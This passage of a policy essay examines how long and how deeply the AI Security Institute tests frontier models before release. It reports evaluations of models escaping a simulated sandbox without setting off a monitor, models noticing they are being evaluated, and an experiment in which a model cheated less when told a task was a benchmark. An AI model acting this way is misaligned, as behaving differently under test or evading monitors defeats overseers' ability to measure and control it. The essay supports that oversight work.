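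- Standard tests add elicitation by hand, new methods of attack and some work by outside experts, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests take several weeks. They involve extensive attacks by experts and sometimes studies of how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

These figures date from before AISI changed its name in February 2025. AISI described the tiers as a pilot and an ideal. Better automation may have since shortened some of the work. The table applies the figures to three lead times, measured in calendar days from first access to release.

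| Step | Three days | One week | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | yes, if prepared | yes | yes, with repeats |
| Fixing faults and rerunning tests | very little | some | yes |
| Elicitation by hand | almost none | a start | yes |
| Extensive expert attacks, studies with people | no | no | perhaps begun |
| Checked report before release | a short summary at best | for the automated tests, if all goes well | for the light and standard tests |

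When testers have only three days, the biggest loss is follow-up testing. A surprising result on the second day should lead to deeper tests, but the developer releases the model before anyone can run them. A reassuring result is also weak evidence, because AISI doesn't know how often its light tests miss something that deeper ones would find.

A week is a little better, but it has only five working days. AISI had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and called the result a preliminary exploration, which is roughly consistent with the table.

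Even four weeks may be too short for AISI to complete every tier of testing. If it finishes each tier before starting the next, the light and standard tests together take two to four weeks, and the elevated tests take several more weeks. AISI could save time by starting the standard tests as soon as the first automated results come in, but the elevated tests would still be rushed.

Prepared tests also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Claude Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks in one test set on every attempt, even with a tight limit on computing. A set like that can show that a model is very capable but can't measure its limits. Testers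 need harder tasks to do that, and one week is too short to write them.

### Recommended minimums

Charnock and colleagues describe evaluation periods ranging from no access before release, to less than a week, to more than 20 business days. They argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on existing tools and can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. With longer periods, testers can build tests for the particular model and run them often enough to trust the results. Longer periods also help developers, because testers with more time are less likely to report a danger that isn't there.

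The paper also lists the drawbacks of giving testers more time. The developer's staff have to oversee the work for longer, the release may slip, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer describe it.

The EU code sets the only numerical minimum, 20 business days (four weeks). Charnock and colleagues call this "appropriate" for most model evaluations in one place and a requirement in another. Either way, "most" allows exceptions. AISI's eight days of misalignment tests on Claude Opus 4.5 were less than a third of that period, but the code doesn't entitle AISI to anything. AISI asks for "sufficient time" in line with its tiers in its own list of what it needs.

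Twenty business days seems a sensible default for a company's new flagship model but too long for a small update. The time needed also depends on how many people are testing. Charnock and colleagues assume the same number of staff throughout, but AISI has grown a lot since 2023, and it sometimes has several models to test at once. AISI could therefore do either much more or less work on a model in a week in 2026 than in a week in 2024.

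### Depth of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can ask the model questions and read its output. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it on their own material. With white-box access, they can fully inspect and alter those workings.

Black-box access ranges from something close to ordinary customer access to a model with its raw reasoning visible, its external filters off or its trained refusals removed. Most of the special access on record for AISI, such as the full reasoning of several Claude models, is still black-box. AISI wants more access than this, including a helpful-only version (one without trained refusals) and fine-tuning.

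Testers need more time if the model they can access often refuses tasks. In one test, AISI measured how often models could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, without setting off a monitor. According to 凤凰网 (ifeng), Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, although its external safeguards were off. At that rate, AISI would need about 280 runs to get 100 usable ones. A helpful-only version would probably have refused far less often.

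Testers also need time to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in 50, testers have to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers with grey-box access can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and can often use them to estimate such a rate from far fewer attempts.

Technical documents help testers decide where to look. AISI asks for regular discussions with the developer's own testers, details of the planned safeguards, and the developer's internal results to compare with AISI's own. Developers can offer much less. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR couldn't check this without seeing those results.

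Deep access can't fully make up for a short testing period. Testers need time to prepare and run fine-tuning, and then to test the altered model. Documents also lose much of their value if testers don't have time to read them.

### The two Mythos Preview snapshots

AISI tested two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and got noticeably different results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first set. The model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours, in three of ten attempts. It never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network.

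A newer snapshot completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI used up to 100 million tokens per attempt in both rounds, so a larger computing budget probably doesn't explain the improvement.

Six out of ten against three out of ten is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce a gap that wide in roughly one in four comparisons of equally capable snapshots. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real difference more likely. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, provides separate support. It distinguishes an "early" internal version of Mythos Preview from a "much stronger" one from April, and says Anthropic released the April version to its partners.

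AISI received the newer snapshot after publishing its first results, which came after the model's announcement on 7 April. Its first snapshot was probably the one Epoch AI calls early, though this is unconfirmed. If so, AISI's test before release understated the capabilities of the version partners were about to get. In that case, extra days with the first snapshot would only have given AISI a more precise measurement of the weaker version.

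### When a model suspects a test

Testers also have to judge whether a model behaves the same way outside the test. AISI warns that models may change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation, which could make the results less reliable. In 96% of runs in one AISI pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested, dismiss it and carry on as before, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often suspicion affected the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. Its investigators examine the model's internal activity and count a transcript only if the suspicion is connected to something the model chose to do. By this measure, the figure was 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos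 5.1. The 96% and 43% figures can't be compared because they come from different tests.

Neither figure shows how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card has little or nothing on this.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment on Fable 5.2, the public model released alongside Mythos 5.2. peralice gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% without it, 53% with it). The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. But if the pattern holds more widely, tests will tend to make the newer model look more honest than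 it is in use.

An experiment like peralice's at least doubles the number of runs, since testers have to run each test with and without the clue. Testers with three days will probably skip it. More time also lets them build more realistic scenarios, though a model might recognise those too.

### AISI's pause in 2026

Problems at AISI sometimes limit testing time. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI stopped all related tests within about an hour, and also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models.

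AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs the tests. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that most evaluation activity could resume that week, so the pause lasted about nine weeks. Several of AISI's teams worked on the security changes, which presumably left them less time for testing.

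OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while AISI had paused its most dangerous tests for all developers. The pause is a likely reason why the model's system card has no cyber capability tests by AISI, although neither OpenAI nor AISI has confirmed this. If it is the reason, the missing tests don't suggest that OpenAI gave AISI too little time.

The new rules may also affect AISI's findings. Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI had allowed it because real attackers have it, so a model tested without it may appear slightly less capable than it is. That is a reasonable tradeoff to avoid accidentally attacking strangers' software, but it makes results from before and after the pause harder to compare.

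### The developers' case for short windows

A developer earns nothing from a finished model until it releases the model, and a competitor may release a better one in the meantime. Anthropic released a model about every three weeks in the spring and summer of 2026. If AISI had tested each one for four weeks, every test would have overlapped with the next for about a week, and Anthropic's staff would have been supporting both.

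Security is another reason to keep access short. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of risk from outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended. Their study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, had Google's support and did not cover government testers. The risk may be lower at AISI because it has government security rules and experts, but its July incident is a reason for caution about long, unsupervised tests.

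Developers can reduce these risks without giving testers less time. The model can stay on the developer's servers while testers use it remotely, through accounts that expire on an agreed date. Charnock and colleagues think such measures could probably address most of the risk.

The developers' best argument is that if testers need four weeks before release, they have to start on a snapshot that will be at least four weeks old by then. Mythos Preview is a good example of what can go wrong.

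But the AI Security Institute has considered doing most of the testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the release version to stand in for it. Testers could spend several weeks connecting the early version to their systems, fixing faults in their tests and working out the best prompts. They could then repeat the automated tests on the near-final version, which takes a few days. The developer would have to share the model sooner but wouldn't have to delay the release by much, unless the final results were bad.

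AISI called it an open question how similar a proxy has to be to the model it stands in for. Given what happened with Mythos Preview, it would be unwise to skip the final round of testing, however similar the two versions look.

Testing early also helps with risks that arise before release, which a test in the last week is too late to address. A company's own staff and AI agents use a model before customers do, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge "during AI development itself".

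Testing can also continue after release, when the slowest studies may be easier to arrange. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that evaluation before deployment is still necessary, but that control should rely more on staged releases, live monitoring and incident handling. A staged release gives testers some extra time because they can keep working while only a few approved customers have the model.
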